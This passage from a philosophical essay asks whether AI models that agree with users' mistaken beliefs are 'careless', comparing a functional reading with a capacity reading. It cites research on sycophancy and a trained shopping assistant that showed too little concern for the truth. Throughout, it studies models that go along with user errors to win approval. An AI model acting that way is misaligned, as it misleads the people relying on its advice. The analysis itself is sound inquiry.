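The concern reading needs more evidence than one conversation, because a single lapse shows little about what someone cares about. A model that regularly recognised users' mistakes but agreed with them to win approval would be a better candidate for carelessness in this sense. Liang and colleagues speak of a model's "effective belief" and its "effective intent", meaning the outcomes it prioritises. If concern is just a matter of priorities, their trained shopping assistant showed too little concern for the truth, but if concern requires feelings, the experiment provides no evidence about it.

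On the functional reading, whether the replies are careless depends on why the models agreed, not on their difference in ability. If training favoured agreement because users liked it, both models' replies are careless. But Shapira and colleagues found that users' false beliefs influenced models about as much when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would. If Owen's model was treating his confidence as evidence, its reply wasn't produced for its effect on him, and the functional reading gives us no reason to call it careless.

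### Why the better reasoner can be careless

On the capacity reading, improving a model can make it careless for the first time. Suppose the weaker model gives in to all 100 users who make Owen's mistake, and its developers improve it until it gives in to only ten. The original 100 failures weren't careless, because the model couldn't have done better, but the remaining ten may be.

This is a weak objection to the reading, because we accept the same result for people. We criticise a professional basketball player, but not a beginner, for missing a layup. Carelessness on this reading is a failure to use an ability, so someone with more abilities has more ways to be careless. Raz thought that people affirm that they have an ability when they accept responsibility for a lapse, and admit that they lack it when they plead that they couldn't help it.

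The result would be absurd if "careless" measured how bad the advice is. Owen should prefer the model that makes ten mistakes to the one that makes a hundred, whatever we call the mistakes. A company also couldn't escape criticism by making its model too weak to be careless, because the company itself would then be careless, like someone who gets drunk and pleads that he couldn't see the danger.

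A more serious difficulty is that abilities develop gradually, so there may be no particular point at which an improving model's failures become careless. But we have the same difficulty with children, and we deal with it by expecting more of them as they become more capable. On the capacity reading, a model's failures can likewise be open to more criticism as its ability becomes more reliable, without an exact threshold.

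This reading leaves us without a word for what is wrong with the weaker model, which gives Owen equally bad advice and will keep doing so. We can call its influence careless in the functional sense if its agreement exists to please him, or we can say that the model is unfit to give advice.
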